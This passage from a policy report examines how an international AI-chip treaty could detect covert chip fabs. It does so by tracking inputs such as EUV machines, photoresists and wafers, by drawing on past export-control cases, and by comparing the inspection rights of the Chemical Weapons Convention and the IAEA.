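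The internal emails also show why a supplier might not want to examine a sale too closely. Applied Materials expected to lose $112 million to $150 million a year in implanter sales if SMIC turned to foreign competitors. SMIC told the company that implanters were delaying the expansion of one of its fabs. Toolmakers therefore learn about new production lines early, though in this case the fabs' locations were already well known.

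### A concealed customer at TSMC

Huawei obtained chips that American rules barred TSMC from making for it. In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a TSMC-made processor inside one of Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators. TSMC informed the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the processor. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. The United States put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

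In March 2025, CSIS reported that government officials estimated TSMC had made more than two million of these processors. Reuters reported the following month that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

Every input in this case went to a well-known fab for its normal business, so tracking inputs would have revealed nothing. The evidence came from opening up a finished product. The same technique might help detect an undeclared fab, since a chip's structure gives clues about the process that made it. Inspectors could buy AI chips on the open market and look for any that no declared fab could have produced. This would work only if some of the hidden fab's chips left the state's control.

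The United States responded in January 2025 with a foundry due diligence rule, under which BIS presumes that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless the manufacturer or packager can show otherwise. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption. The remaining ways depend on where the chip's designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires foreign foundries to check whether their customers have direct or indirect Chinese owners. A treaty could apply a similar presumption to chip-making machines, treating each as suitable for making AI chips unless the buyer showed that it was not.

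In a smaller case, GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer, sent 74 shipments of wafers worth $17.1 million to a packaging company linked to SMIC without the required licences. An error in its records had kept the packaging company's name out of its screening software. GlobalFoundries reported the mistake voluntarily and paid $500,000 in November 2024, about 3% of the value of the goods, while Applied Materials paid 200%. Such a large difference gives companies a reason to search their own records and report violations, which requires very little work from an inspectorate.

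### Moving production across the border

Companies can also legally avoid an export control. In July 2019, during a dispute with South Korea, Japan began requiring individual licences to export hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and related chemicals there. Fabs use hydrogen fluoride to etch and clean wafers. According to a World Bank analysis that CSIS describes, Japanese firms moved production of the controlled chemicals to subsidiaries in South Korea. This was legal because Japan had no rule covering goods made abroad with Japanese technology.

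A regime that counted materials only at the border would miss supplies that never cross one. An agreement on chip inputs would therefore need to require states to declare their makers of gases and photoresists, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for producers of scheduled chemicals.

### What the draft agreement requires

Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have a new technical body, the CTB, coordinate monitoring of chip factories and "key inputs", partly so that nobody could set up an unmonitored supply chain. Monitoring would start with fabrication of processors and high-bandwidth memory and continue through testing, packaging and installation. A factory would have to stop making AI chips if the CTB could not track its output.

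The draft sets different rules for different sales.

| Item sold | Within or between parties | To non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumed approval, with tracking by the CTB | Presumed denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Approval only by consensus of the Executive Council | Presumed denial |
| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | No restriction | Only with CTB authorisation and tracking |
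| Materials and consumables | No separate rule | No separate rule |

Equipment gets stricter treatment than chips because an AI chip is typically useful for a few years, while a fab can produce chips for many. Scher and colleagues worry most about a state that joins the agreement, buys enough equipment to build its own supply chain, and then withdraws. The Council would therefore consider the risk of withdrawal as well as diversion before approving a sale. It could also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips to prevent stockpiling.

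The Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, so either could block a sale. Read literally, the rule also covers sales within a country, so the United States could veto a Chinese toolmaker's sale to a Chinese fab, and China could veto the equivalent American sale. The Netherlands and Japan, which make much of the equipment, would have no vote unless they joined the Council.

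A larger gap is that the draft treats equipment for AI chips differently from equipment for other advanced chips, even though many machines can make both. An ion implanter bought for a fab that makes phone processors could cross a border between parties without restriction, and the buyer could later move it to a hidden fab. The draft leaves the definitions of AI chips and their factories to annexes that nobody has written yet, and those annexes would determine how much of the trade the strict rule covers.

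The provisions for finished chips are much more specific. Each state would give the CTB a register of its larger chip clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. The state would also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within its own territory, and wait for approval. The draft has no equivalent register for lithography machines or deliveries of photoresist. Its notes suggest starting with high-bandwidth memory, processors, packaging and "key inputs such as EUV lithography machines". A treaty draft on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a 2025 book on superintelligence, has the same starting list.

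### How other proposals treat inputs

Chip-making equipment receives even less attention in other proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten categorized the measures in eight proposals, including Scher and colleagues' draft agreement. Seven include a registry of chip locations, six include tracking of chip production, and three include inspections of fabs. Only the draft agreement and the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues include export controls on fab equipment. The taxonomy has no separate category for gases, photoresists or spare parts.

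This partly reflects the belief that a covert fab is not a pressing danger. Koopmanschap and Barten say an agreement has to prevent misuse of monitored chips, bring every new chip under monitoring, and find chips that are already hidden. They consider the second task achievable today because so few companies make the critical components. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at the few critical fabs and suppliers.

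They assess only technical feasibility, leaving out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. They also do not model how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. That omission matters a great deal for undeclared fabs, because the state hiding the fab would also be enforcing the rules on its territory.

How much a small hidden fab matters depends heavily on where an agreement sets its limits. Proposals usually measure AI training by the total number of arithmetic operations, and Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴. They calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a leading model from 2022, would need about two years to reach that limit. If the work divided evenly, 1,000 H100s would need only 12 days:

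2 years × 16 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 12 days

Two other proposals in the taxonomy set their strict limit at 10²⁷ operations, which the same 1,000 chips would take about 32 years to reach. A covert fab that could make only a few thousand chips, or a larger number of slower ones, might therefore threaten the first agreement but not the other two.

### Where the chemical and nuclear analogies break down

Scher and colleagues cite older agreements mainly to show that states have accepted similar obligations before. For restrictions on transfers, they cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, along with CoCom, whose lists included semiconductors. For factory monitoring, they cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed 13 years of inspections at former production sites. Inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving these sites and in some cases X-ray them.

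AI treaty proposals also follow the same bargain as nuclear safeguards, in which a state accepts inspection and in return may use the technology for peaceful purposes. Under the draft treaty, parties could keep buying AI chips, while non-parties could not. The Chemical Weapons Convention gave states a similar reason to join by banning trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties.

The main difference they identify is that inspectors cannot easily tell what a chip does from its appearance. A missile inspector could look for an object of a certain size and weight, but a crate of AI processors looks much like a crate of other electronics. But they note that the IAEA already verifies many kinds of components and materials, partly by publishing guidelines that help companies design easily inspected factories. They add that current AI chips have distinctive features, such as large amounts of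 high-bandwidth memory.

That reply is more convincing for finished chips than for inputs. The IAEA's strongest tool is accounting for nuclear material, which inspectors can measure and which every weapons programme needs. No chip input has quite that role. EUV machines are easy to recognise, but a fab making older chips doesn't need them, and inspectors can't tell from a cylinder of doping gas which chips it will help to make. A hidden fab may also leave no equivalent of the uranium particles that Baker discusses.

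### Has anyone drawn up a schedule of inputs?

No AI proposal appears to contain a schedule in the Convention's sense, with a declaration threshold, reporting dates and inspection rules for each input. The closest equivalent is Al Ramiah and colleagues' register of critical items.

Export control lists are more precise than any of the treaty proposals. They specify wavelengths, purities and types of machine, and companies already know how to classify their products under them. Treaty drafters could reuse that technical language, but governments set most of the cut-offs for a different purpose, to keep the most advanced equipment from a rival. Companies can still sell the older machines that a hidden fab could use.

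## Which chip inputs could be listed, and at what thresholds?

Treaty drafters could draw up a schedule of chip inputs by adapting the tests governments already use for chemical and nuclear goods. The list in this section is illustrative. For a real one, engineers would need to check each entry, and drafters would need better trade data to set each threshold.

### Four tests for an input

The criteria behind the OPCW's schedules and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list suggest four tests for chip inputs: how specific the item is to advanced chips, how few firms make it, how easily a fab could replace it, and whether inspectors can count individual units.

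No input perfectly singles out AI chips. Most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants support, but *If Anyone Builds It* notes that some of the same processes also make smartphone chips. An inspectorate would therefore have to track equipment going to phone-chip fabs too. High-bandwidth memory comes closest to being specific to AI.

The tests can also conflict. Every fab needs blank wafers, and suppliers can mark each one with a unique number, but so many firms buy wafers that tracking the numbers would be a burden. Immersion lithography machines make many ordinary chips, which is a reason not to control them strictly. But they are also the best substitute for EUV machines, so leaving them off the list would give a hidden fab an obvious alternative.

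### An illustrative list

The table sorts ten inputs into three tiers, with the strictest rules in tier 1.

| Tier | Input | Reason for the tier | Possible threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EUV lithography machines | One maker, no equal substitute, and a serial number on each | Every machine |
| 1 | Optics and light sources for EUV machines | Very few firms can make them, and a machine cannot run without them | Every unit |
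| 1 | EUV mask blanks, the coated plates that become photomasks | Few makers and no other large use; every new chip design needs fresh ones | Every blank |
| 1 | Immersion lithography machines | Common in ordinary fabs, but the best substitute for EUV | Every machine |
| 2 | Etching, deposition and ion-implantation machines | Easy to count, but every fab uses them and several countries make them | Every machine for 300 mm wafers |
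| 2 | High-bandwidth memory stacks | Three makers and a close link to AI chips, but they sell millions | 100 stacks a year |
| 2 | EUV photoresists | Few makers and a specific use, but fabs use them up | Every bottle |
| 3 | Tungsten hexafluoride and disilane | Several makers, and many ordinary chip factories buy them | Producers of more than 1 tonne a year |
| 3 | Blank 300 mm wafers | Essential, but ordinary fabs buy enormous numbers | Producers of more than 100,000 a year |
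| 3 | Bulk gases such as nitrogen and argon | Industry uses them everywhere, and a supplier can make them on site | No regular declaration |

For tier 1, the seller's and buyer's governments would both notify the inspectorate before each transfer, as they do for Schedule 1 chemicals. The owner would also report any later move, including one within the same country. For tier 2, governments would list every shipment in a quarterly report, and declared fabs would report each year how much they had used and how much they had left. Reporting what is left would avoid a gap in the chemical regime, which does not require states to declare stocks of Schedule 2 chemicals. For tier 3, producers would declare their sites and output, and governments would declare yearly trade totals for the wafers and the two listed gases.

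The threshold for memory could depend on the size of cluster an AI agreement allows. Scher and colleagues would prohibit clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. If each accelerator needs about six stacks of memory, 16 accelerators need 96, so a threshold of 100 stacks would roughly match the largest cluster allowed outside those facilities. An agreement with a higher limit could set a higher threshold.

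Mask blanks need a different approach, because the number a fab buys is a poor measure of how many chips it makes. A design with 20 EUV layers needs at least 20 good masks, and a fab can use the same set for thousands of wafers. A state could therefore start production with a few dozen blanks, so even a threshold of 50 a year might leave the whole purchase undeclared.

### How many wafers would a hidden programme need?

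Suppose a state secretly wants to make 100,000 AI accelerators, the upper figure in Barnett's estimate for training a leading model. Each accelerator has one processor die, the piece of silicon cut from the wafer, with an area of 814 mm². That is the size of the die in Nvidia's H100. A common approximation gives the number of dies that fit on a round wafer:

dies per wafer = π × d² ÷ (4 × S) − π × d ÷ √(2 × S)

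Here d is the wafer's diameter in millimetres and S is the area of one die in square millimetres. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer:

86.8 − 23.4 ≈ 63 whole dies

If 60% of those dies are free of defects, each wafer yields about 38 working processors, and the state needs about 2,650 wafers. A new fab working in secret might do much worse, so the table also includes lower yields. The last column compares the wafers needed with expected world shipments in 2026.

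| Share of dies that work | Good processors per wafer | Wafers needed | Share of world shipments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 1,980 | 1 in 66,000 |
| 60% | 38 | 2,650 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 30% | 19 | 5,290 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 10% | 6 | 15,900 | 1 in 8,300 |

The world figure comes from a forecast by SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, of 14.42 billion square inches of silicon for 2026, reported in DoNews' *SEMI预测2026年全球硅晶圆出货量增11.8%* (2026). A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 110 square inches, so this equals about 132 million 300 mm wafers. The comparison is approximate because some of the silicon is in smaller wafers.

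Actual wafer shipments rose from 3,573 million square inches in the second quarter of 2026 to 3,756 million in the third, according to Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026). The increase equals about 1.7 million 300 mm wafers, more than 600 times the number the hidden programme needs for its processors at a 60% yield.

These figures leave out memory, which would take more silicon than the processors. If each accelerator had five stacks of eight memory dies, the programme would need four million dies. At 100 mm² per die and a 60% yield, they would take about 10,000 more wafers. The total would still be only about one in 10,000 of the year's wafers. A state without its own memory lines would have to obtain half a million finished stacks, which is a good reason to list the stacks separately.

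Weight thresholds like those for chemicals would work badly for wafers. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams, so 2,650 of them weigh roughly 340 kg. Under Schedule 3's 30-tonne threshold, a state could import enough undeclared wafers for almost nine million processors. Even the one-tonne threshold for Schedule 2 precursors would allow enough for nearly 300,000.

Photoresist quantities are also small. If each coat takes two millilitres, putting 20 coats of EUV resist on 2,650 wafers takes about 106 litres. One litre covers 25 wafers, or about 950 processors, which is why every bottle is counted in the illustrative list.

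### Why mismatches would hide wafers but not a machine

Suppose the state already has a large legitimate chip industry that imports five million wafers a year. A 1% gap between the exporter's and importer's figures would be 50,000 wafers, almost 19 times what the programme needs for its processors. Suppliers usually pack these wafers in boxes of 25, so the programme would need 106 boxes. A single year-end delivery could create a gap of that size.

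Fixed thresholds do not solve this. The inspectorate would miss the diversion if it investigated only gaps above 10,000 wafers. Lowering the threshold to 1,000 would catch it, but inspectors would probably spend most of their time on clerical errors, judging by the chemical trade, where about 70% of the larger transfers fail to match.

EUV machines are much easier to track because there are so few. ASML sold 48 in 2025, up from 44 in 2024, according to *Financial performance* in its 2025 annual report. Four of the 48 were High-NA machines, a newer type that prints finer features. ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordot döntött az ASML 2026 harmadik negyedévében* (2026). If one declaration records six machines going to a country and the other records five, the difference can't come from a unit or concentration rule, and someone can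 ask the factory for the sixth machine's serial number.

The threshold for EUV machines has to be one, because a single missing machine could be enough for the whole programme. In Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, ASML puts the speed of its main EUV model at 220 wafers an hour, up from 160 for the previous generation. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures, 2,650 wafers need 53,000 exposures, or about ten days at full speed. A machine running half the time could pattern enough wafers in a year for about 1.8 million processors. Real fabs fall short of the rated speed, but a tenth of that output would still exceed 100,000 processors.

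Inspectors would need to check that machines are still where their owners declared them, because a buyer could import one honestly and move it later. They could check dozens or even hundreds of machines a year, but they could not track 132 million wafers. An EUV machine also weighs well over 100 tonnes and needs specialists to take it apart and reinstall it, so moving one would involve many people who might reveal the move.

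High demand for lithography machines should make their sales easier to notice for the next few years. ASML expects demand to exceed its planned supply in 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers have already asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. An inspectorate that received order data as well as delivery data could learn about a planned fab years before its machines arrived.

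### Which listing rules carry over?

The Convention's tiers are worth copying, but chip regulators should rank inputs by how few firms make them and how easily inspectors can count them. This would direct effort to the items most likely to reveal a hidden fab. The Convention ranks chemicals largely by how dangerous they are, but ranking chip inputs by importance would put almost everything in the top tier, because a hidden fab needs wafers as much as it needs a lithography machine.

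Yearly thresholds suit consumables better than machines. EUV photoresist spoils, so a fab's purchases over a year roughly limit how much it can produce. A lithography machine can run for decades. If a regime required declarations only from buyers of two or more machines a year, a state could buy one every year and have ten after a decade without declaring any. The threshold for equipment should therefore apply to the total a state holds. No practical threshold for tier 3 materials could rule out a violation, because one wafer can produce more than twice the 16 processors that Scher and colleagues would allow in an unmonitored cluster. Declarations of these materials would mainly show inspectors where the producers are.

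The nuclear "especially designed" test would be even more useful for the parts of EUV machines than for the machines themselves. No simple performance figure separates a mirror made for an EUV machine from other precision mirrors, but the mirror's drawings and part number show what the manufacturer made it for.

Technical cut-offs suit machines that make many kinds of chip. For example, a rule could cover every lithography machine with a numerical aperture above 1. A lens can exceed 1 only if the light reaches the wafer through a liquid or something similar, so this rule would catch the immersion machines that the Wassenaar formula misses. EUV machines have lower numerical apertures, so they would need a separate entry based on wavelength.

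A minimum performance level also covers better machines that come later. An entry written ten years ago for all EUV machines would have included the High-NA machines that Intel has begun using in volume production, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Older equipment is harder to classify because fabs can upgrade it after delivery. ASML carried out a significant number of upgrades to installed EUV machines in 2025. A list should therefore also cover upgrade kits and software, and classify a machine by the best performance it can reach with them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group already does something similar for software that unlocks frequency changers.

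A catch-all control could work better for chips than it has for nuclear goods. Nuclear exporters have to judge whether a buyer secretly intends to make weapons. If an AI agreement required states to declare all their fabs, the inspectorate could give suppliers the addresses. A seller of process gases or cleanroom equipment would then only have to check whether the delivery address was on the list. Any order of chip-making goods for another address would need an explanation. A buyer could still give a declared fab's address and send the goods elsewhere, as Iran's middleman could have done with pressure gauges, so the rule would need to cover deliveries as well as sales.

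Requiring both sides to report each shipment is worthwhile in tiers 1 and 2. For Schedule 1 chemicals, where governments report individual transfers, nearly all of the reports match. In tier 3, comparing two sets of annual totals would mostly lead to correspondence about differences in units and dates. Reports from both sides also wouldn't help verify domestic sales if the government hiding the fab can control both companies. Toolmakers would have to report those sales directly to the inspectorate, and inspectors would need another way to check them.

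The drafters would need to revise the list often, whatever rules they chose, because chip-making equipment changes quickly. ASML's main EUV model became more than a third faster in a single generation, whereas the Additional Protocol's export-reporting list has not changed since 1997.

### Spare parts and service visits

A seller can check a machine's location once at delivery and many more times during maintenance. ASML's service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales. By the end of September 2026, this business had brought in more than in all of 2025, judging by the first-half figures from ASML (2026) and the €3.3 billion that Evertiq reports for the third quarter. These totals suggest that customers depend closely on the supplier, but they do not show how often engineers visit each machine, because they combine routine service with upgrades.

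An engineer could record the machine's serial number, location and running hours at each visit. The machine's diagnostic data could show whether it was still operating between visits. The inspectorate would need only a small part of this information and could exclude anything about the customer's products.

Inspectors could also use orders for parts to do a simple version of nuclear material accounting. Suppose each EUV machine wears out one collector, the mirror that gathers light from the source, every year. If a fab with ten declared machines orders 12 collectors in a year, it may be keeping two as spares or supplying two machines elsewhere. If it orders eight, two of its declared machines may be idle or missing. Wear depends on use, though, and ASML says some customers' heavier use of their machines helped raise its service sales in 2025. Inspectors would therefore have to compare orders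 with running hours as well as the number of machines.

A stricter rule would let the supplier hand over a new mirror or laser module only when the fab returns the worn one. This would stop a fab from stockpiling parts for another site by repeatedly reporting failures. The fab would still need some spares, because a stopped machine is expensive, but inspectors could agree on the number in advance and count them.

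Sales of second-hand machines need to be declared too. ASML sold 25 used lithography machines in the first nine months of 2026, about one in 12 of its sales, and other dealers also sell them. A buyer who gets a machine from another dealer may still order parts from ASML later. If every request for parts had to include the machine's serial number, the inspectorate could find machines that had changed hands without a declaration.

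If governments suspected a fab of a violation, they could cut off servicing for its machines, which would gradually reduce its output. The United States already requires licences for some servicing in China. But a cutoff would also end the visits that show where the machines are, and give the host country more reason to train its own engineers and copy the parts. An AI agreement might do better to guarantee service to declared fabs for as long as they accept checks, and withdraw it only after a serious violation.

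### Older machines can do more than their specifications suggest

A state could avoid EUV machines by using multiple exposures on immersion machines, as SMIC has done to make seven-nanometre chips for Huawei. The extra steps add cost and usually lower the yield, but a government that wants a secret supply may accept both.

In the earlier example, suppose the yield falls to 30%, so the state needs 5,290 wafers, and three immersion exposures replace each of a wafer's 20 EUV exposures. The state would then need about 317,000 exposures, which would take one immersion machine about 53 days at 250 wafers an hour. A real fab would use several machines, partly because it also has to print the chip's other layers, but it would not need a large fleet.

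For this reason, the illustrative list puts immersion machines in tier 1, even though this greatly increases the number of items to track. ASML sold 653 machines of the older deep-ultraviolet types in 2024 and 2025, compared with 92 EUV machines. The 653 include some simpler models below the proposed cut-off but not the immersion machines made by the Japanese company Nikon. Once it included machines already installed, the inspectorate would probably have to track thousands, which is a lot of work but still far less than tracking wafers.

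Multiple exposures also require more etching and deposition. A fab that orders unusually many etching machines for each lithography machine may be trying to print finer circuits than it has declared. Memory manufacturers need a lot of etching equipment too, so a high ratio would be a reason for a visit rather than evidence of a violation.

Listing every older machine would cover most of the world's chip industry, but a state could make crude AI chips with machines below any sensible cut-off. It would need more chips and much more electricity to get the same computing power. If an agreement set its training limit as low as 10²⁴ operations, governments might have to add simpler lithography machines to tier 2.

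### Parts bought below the list

Iraq bought unlisted components and used them to build listed equipment. Chip-making machines have many components. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, though many of them presumably provide services or ordinary goods unrelated to the machines' critical parts. Listing everything they sell would overwhelm inspectors with reports about items such as screws and cables.

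A better approach is to list only the parts one step back in the supply chain that very few firms can make. For EUV machines, these include the projection mirrors and the powerful lasers that help produce the light. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and a state that obtained every other component would still not have a working machine.

The more immediate danger is that a state buys unlisted parts to repair a machine it already has. Building a lithography machine from components takes years of engineering, but replacing a pump or sensor may take a day. Requiring declarations for every pump would again cover far too much. The catch-all rule could help, since a supplier would notice an order for a specialised machine's parts from an address with no declared fab. But a supplier probably wouldn't notice an ordinary pump ordered through an industrial wholesaler.

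### Stocks that predate the agreement

A declaration system that covers only future trade would miss equipment a state already owns. For large machines, suppliers' records could provide a starting inventory. Parameter's *ASML stock surges on earnings beat while China concerns emerge* reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, ruled out stockpiling as the cause of an expected fall in China sales because the machines ASML had shipped were in chip factories. If ASML knows this from its installation and service work, an inspectorate could compare those records with the fabs a state declares. The inspectorate should get the records directly from suppliers, since a state's declaration may be incomplete, as Syria's was.

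The remark covers only ASML's machines, and a machine in a factory today may not be there in five years. Consumables are harder to trace because suppliers do not install them. Blank wafers and mask blanks also keep much longer than photoresist. Declared fabs would have to report their opening stocks, and inspectors could check these against several years of purchases and output. Some wafers would remain unaccounted for, because fabs scrap many and use others for testing.

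Existing stocks are a larger problem for finished chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and that hundreds of thousands to millions of them have no known owner. The example programme's 100,000 accelerators would be about 0.5% of the total. At the start of an agreement, hiding some existing chips would probably be easier for a state than building a fab. Tracking inputs would become more important as those chips failed or fell behind newer models and the state needed replacements.

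An inspectorate with limited staff might spend its first year or two finding existing chips and recording the serial numbers of lithography machines, and leave gases and wafers until later. Delaying the machine inventory would be riskier than delaying work on gases and wafers, because the state could use the time to move equipment out of known fabs.

### Inputs made at home

Domestic production is the most serious objection to the design. If a state makes an input itself, no foreign declaration can be compared with its own, no foreign engineer visits the machine, and no treaty partner can order the supplier to hand over its records. China already produces wafers, process gases and etching machines.

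For these inputs, the regime would have to rely on declaring and inspecting producers. An AI agreement could require each state to declare its makers of tier 1 and tier 2 items, however little they produced. Inspectors could count machines as they left the toolmaker's factory and follow them to declared fabs. This would be practical for lithography machines, which take a long time to assemble. At a gas plant with thousands of customers, inspectors could do little more than check whether total output seemed reasonable.

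China still buys many foreign machines. ASML says its 2025 sales of deep-ultraviolet machines there were stronger than it expected. Those purchases suggest that domestic alternatives were not yet good or plentiful enough to meet demand, although Chinese fabs may also have been buying ahead of tighter export controls. Foreign suppliers have records of much of the equipment now in China, but those records will cover a smaller share as Chinese toolmakers improve. The inventory would therefore be most complete if an agreement started soon.

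A hidden fab supplied by a hidden toolmaker would be harder to detect. The toolmaker would still need engineers, precision optics and lasers, and importing the optics and lasers might attract attention if the list covered them. If the state could also make those parts, the inspectorate would get no warning from foreign trade records. It would then have to rely on access inside the country, satellite images, intelligence and people willing to report what they had seen.

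## What inspection rights and trade terms would states have to accept?

Where trade records cannot reveal a hidden fab, inspectors would have to enter the country to find it. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the IAEA's agreements both include rights to visit undeclared sites, but governments have rarely used the strongest ones. States would want something in return for admitting inspectors, and the obvious offer is a reliable supply of chip-making equipment.

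### From a question to a challenge inspection

A state that doubts another party's compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention can ask it for an explanation, directly or through the OPCW's Executive Council. Article IX, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, requires a reply within 10 days. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Council can ask again and have a group of experts examine the evidence. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the state can request a special session of the Conference of the States Parties.

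States should try consultation first whenever possible, but any party can request a challenge inspection without it. The inspection can cover any site in the other country, declared or not, and that country has no right to refuse. The request must describe the suspected violation and the information behind it.

The Council has 12 hours to block the inspection, and only on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. Blocking it takes the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, so a few allies cannot protect a suspected state. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

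The table gives the deadlines for an undeclared site, from the OPCW's text of the Convention.

| Latest time, counted from the inspectors' arrival in the country | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before | The Director-General sends the state the request and the site's location |
| 12 hours after | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after | The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another that includes it |
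| 36 hours after | Inspectors reach the perimeter |
| 108 hours after | Inspectors get inside |

The state can therefore have five days' warning before anyone enters. While they wait, inspectors can film the exits, check departing vehicles and take air and soil samples just outside the perimeter. Once inside, they have up to 84 hours unless the state agrees to more. Their final report is due within 30 days after the inspection ends.

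The inspected state controls what inspectors see through "managed access". It may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products. It may also have inspectors pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of inspecting all of them. But it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has kept from view is unrelated to the suspected violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look in from a doorway.

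Inspectors report facts, and governments decide whether those facts show a violation. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that the treaty is vague about who determines whether a state has complied. Some negotiators wanted each state to judge for itself, while others expected the Council to decide. He infers from the voting rules that the Council can make such a finding if two-thirds of its members agree. The Conference can then restrict the state's rights, and either body can take a grave case to the United Nations. Trapp adds that disputes over chemical attacks in Syria and Salisbury have polarised both bodies.

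These voting rules would not work in the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, because its Executive Council would start with only the United States and China. If neither the accuser nor the accused could vote, nobody would be left to decide. Inspections would have to go ahead automatically, and an outside panel might have to judge the results.

### Why states hold back

No state has ever publicly requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) addresses a question from Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross International, who asked why the United States had not requested an inspection if it knew enough about Syria's chemical weapons sites to bomb them in 2018.

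States are probably reluctant to request challenge inspections partly because five days may be long enough to clean up a laboratory, and an inspection that found nothing would make a guilty state look innocent. The accuser may also have to reveal intelligence sources to justify its request. If the Council decides the request was abusive, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the costs. States also have milder options, such as informal questions and technical assistance visits. After nearly 30 years without a challenge inspection, the first request would be a very serious accusation.

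Sudan is a current example. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026) describes allegations, which Sudan denies, that the Sudanese army used chlorine in 2024. In September 2026, The Washington Post reported on documents that pointed to 290 chemical munitions and chlorine shipments originally meant for civilian use. The experts it consulted found the material credible but said establishing the facts would require access to sites and witnesses.

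Some states have used Article IX to ask Sudan for clarification, and the OPCW has offered Sudan technical help, according to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Sky News Arabia's *5 دول تصعّد ضد بورتسودان داخل منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية* (2026) reports that Belgium considered Sudan's replies inadequate given the seriousness of the claims. A challenge inspection could provide the access that the experts described, but nobody has announced a request for one. Sudan sits on the Council that is examining the allegations and will keep its seat until May 2027.

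A chip agreement could make inspections less accusatory by giving each party a yearly quota of inspections to use without alleging a violation. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 each per year, and both carried them out regularly until the pandemic. But those inspections covered declared bases, and states would find it harder to accept a quota for undeclared sites.

National law can also limit access. In the United States, according to BIS, the government needs a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection of a private site unless the owner consents. A judge would want probable cause, and an unexplained order for photoresist might not be enough. American law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

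### How the IAEA reaches undeclared sites

The IAEA's main tool for checking for undeclared work is complementary access, which the Additional Protocol introduced. The agency starts these visits itself, so no government has to accuse another. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) normally requires inspectors to give 24 hours' written notice. If they are already inspecting a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases.

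The IAEA may not use these visits to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". If it finds an inconsistency, it must let the state explain before requesting access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. US federal regulations (eCFR) follow the same sequence, with the Commerce Department passing the IAEA's questions on to the company.

Inspectors' rights depend on whether the state has declared the location. At a factory declared as a maker of centrifuge parts, they may look around, take samples and examine production and shipping records. At an undeclared location, they start with environmental samples and may look around only if the results do not resolve the question. If the state cannot give access, it can offer a neighbouring location or another way to answer the question.

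This rule would work badly for chips. It lets the IAEA look for nuclear traces almost anywhere, but a hidden fab may leave no trace as distinctive. Fabs can release fluorinated gases, but so can display-screen factories. Chip inspectors with the same rights might be allowed to collect dust outside a building but learn very little from it, so they would need the right to look inside from the start.

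The Protocol is a better model for tracking domestic production. States must declare the location and scale of 15 kinds of nuclear-related manufacturing and construction, including making centrifuge rotor tubes, whether or not the products are for export. They must also describe their general plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years. Under an equivalent rule for chips, states would declare toolmakers, photoresist plants and planned fabs. Inspectors could compare the planned fabs with toolmakers' order books.

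Special inspections are an older right under ordinary safeguards agreements. The IAEA can request one if the state's information and routine inspections together don't give it enough to do its job. In the United States, these inspections can extend to additional places if the IAEA requests access and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission then finds it necessary (eCFR).

In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites in North Korea where it suspected undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council. Other governments could draw conclusions from the refusal, but inspectors did not get to examine the suspected waste.

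Even with physical evidence, a finding of non-compliance can take years. Inspectors found uranium particles in samples from three undeclared locations in Iran, the first taken in 2019. In November 2022 the Board decided it was "essential and urgent" for Iran to explain the particles and provide access, according to the IAEA (2023). The Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until June 2025.

| | Challenge inspection | Complementary access | Special inspection |
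|---|---|---|---|
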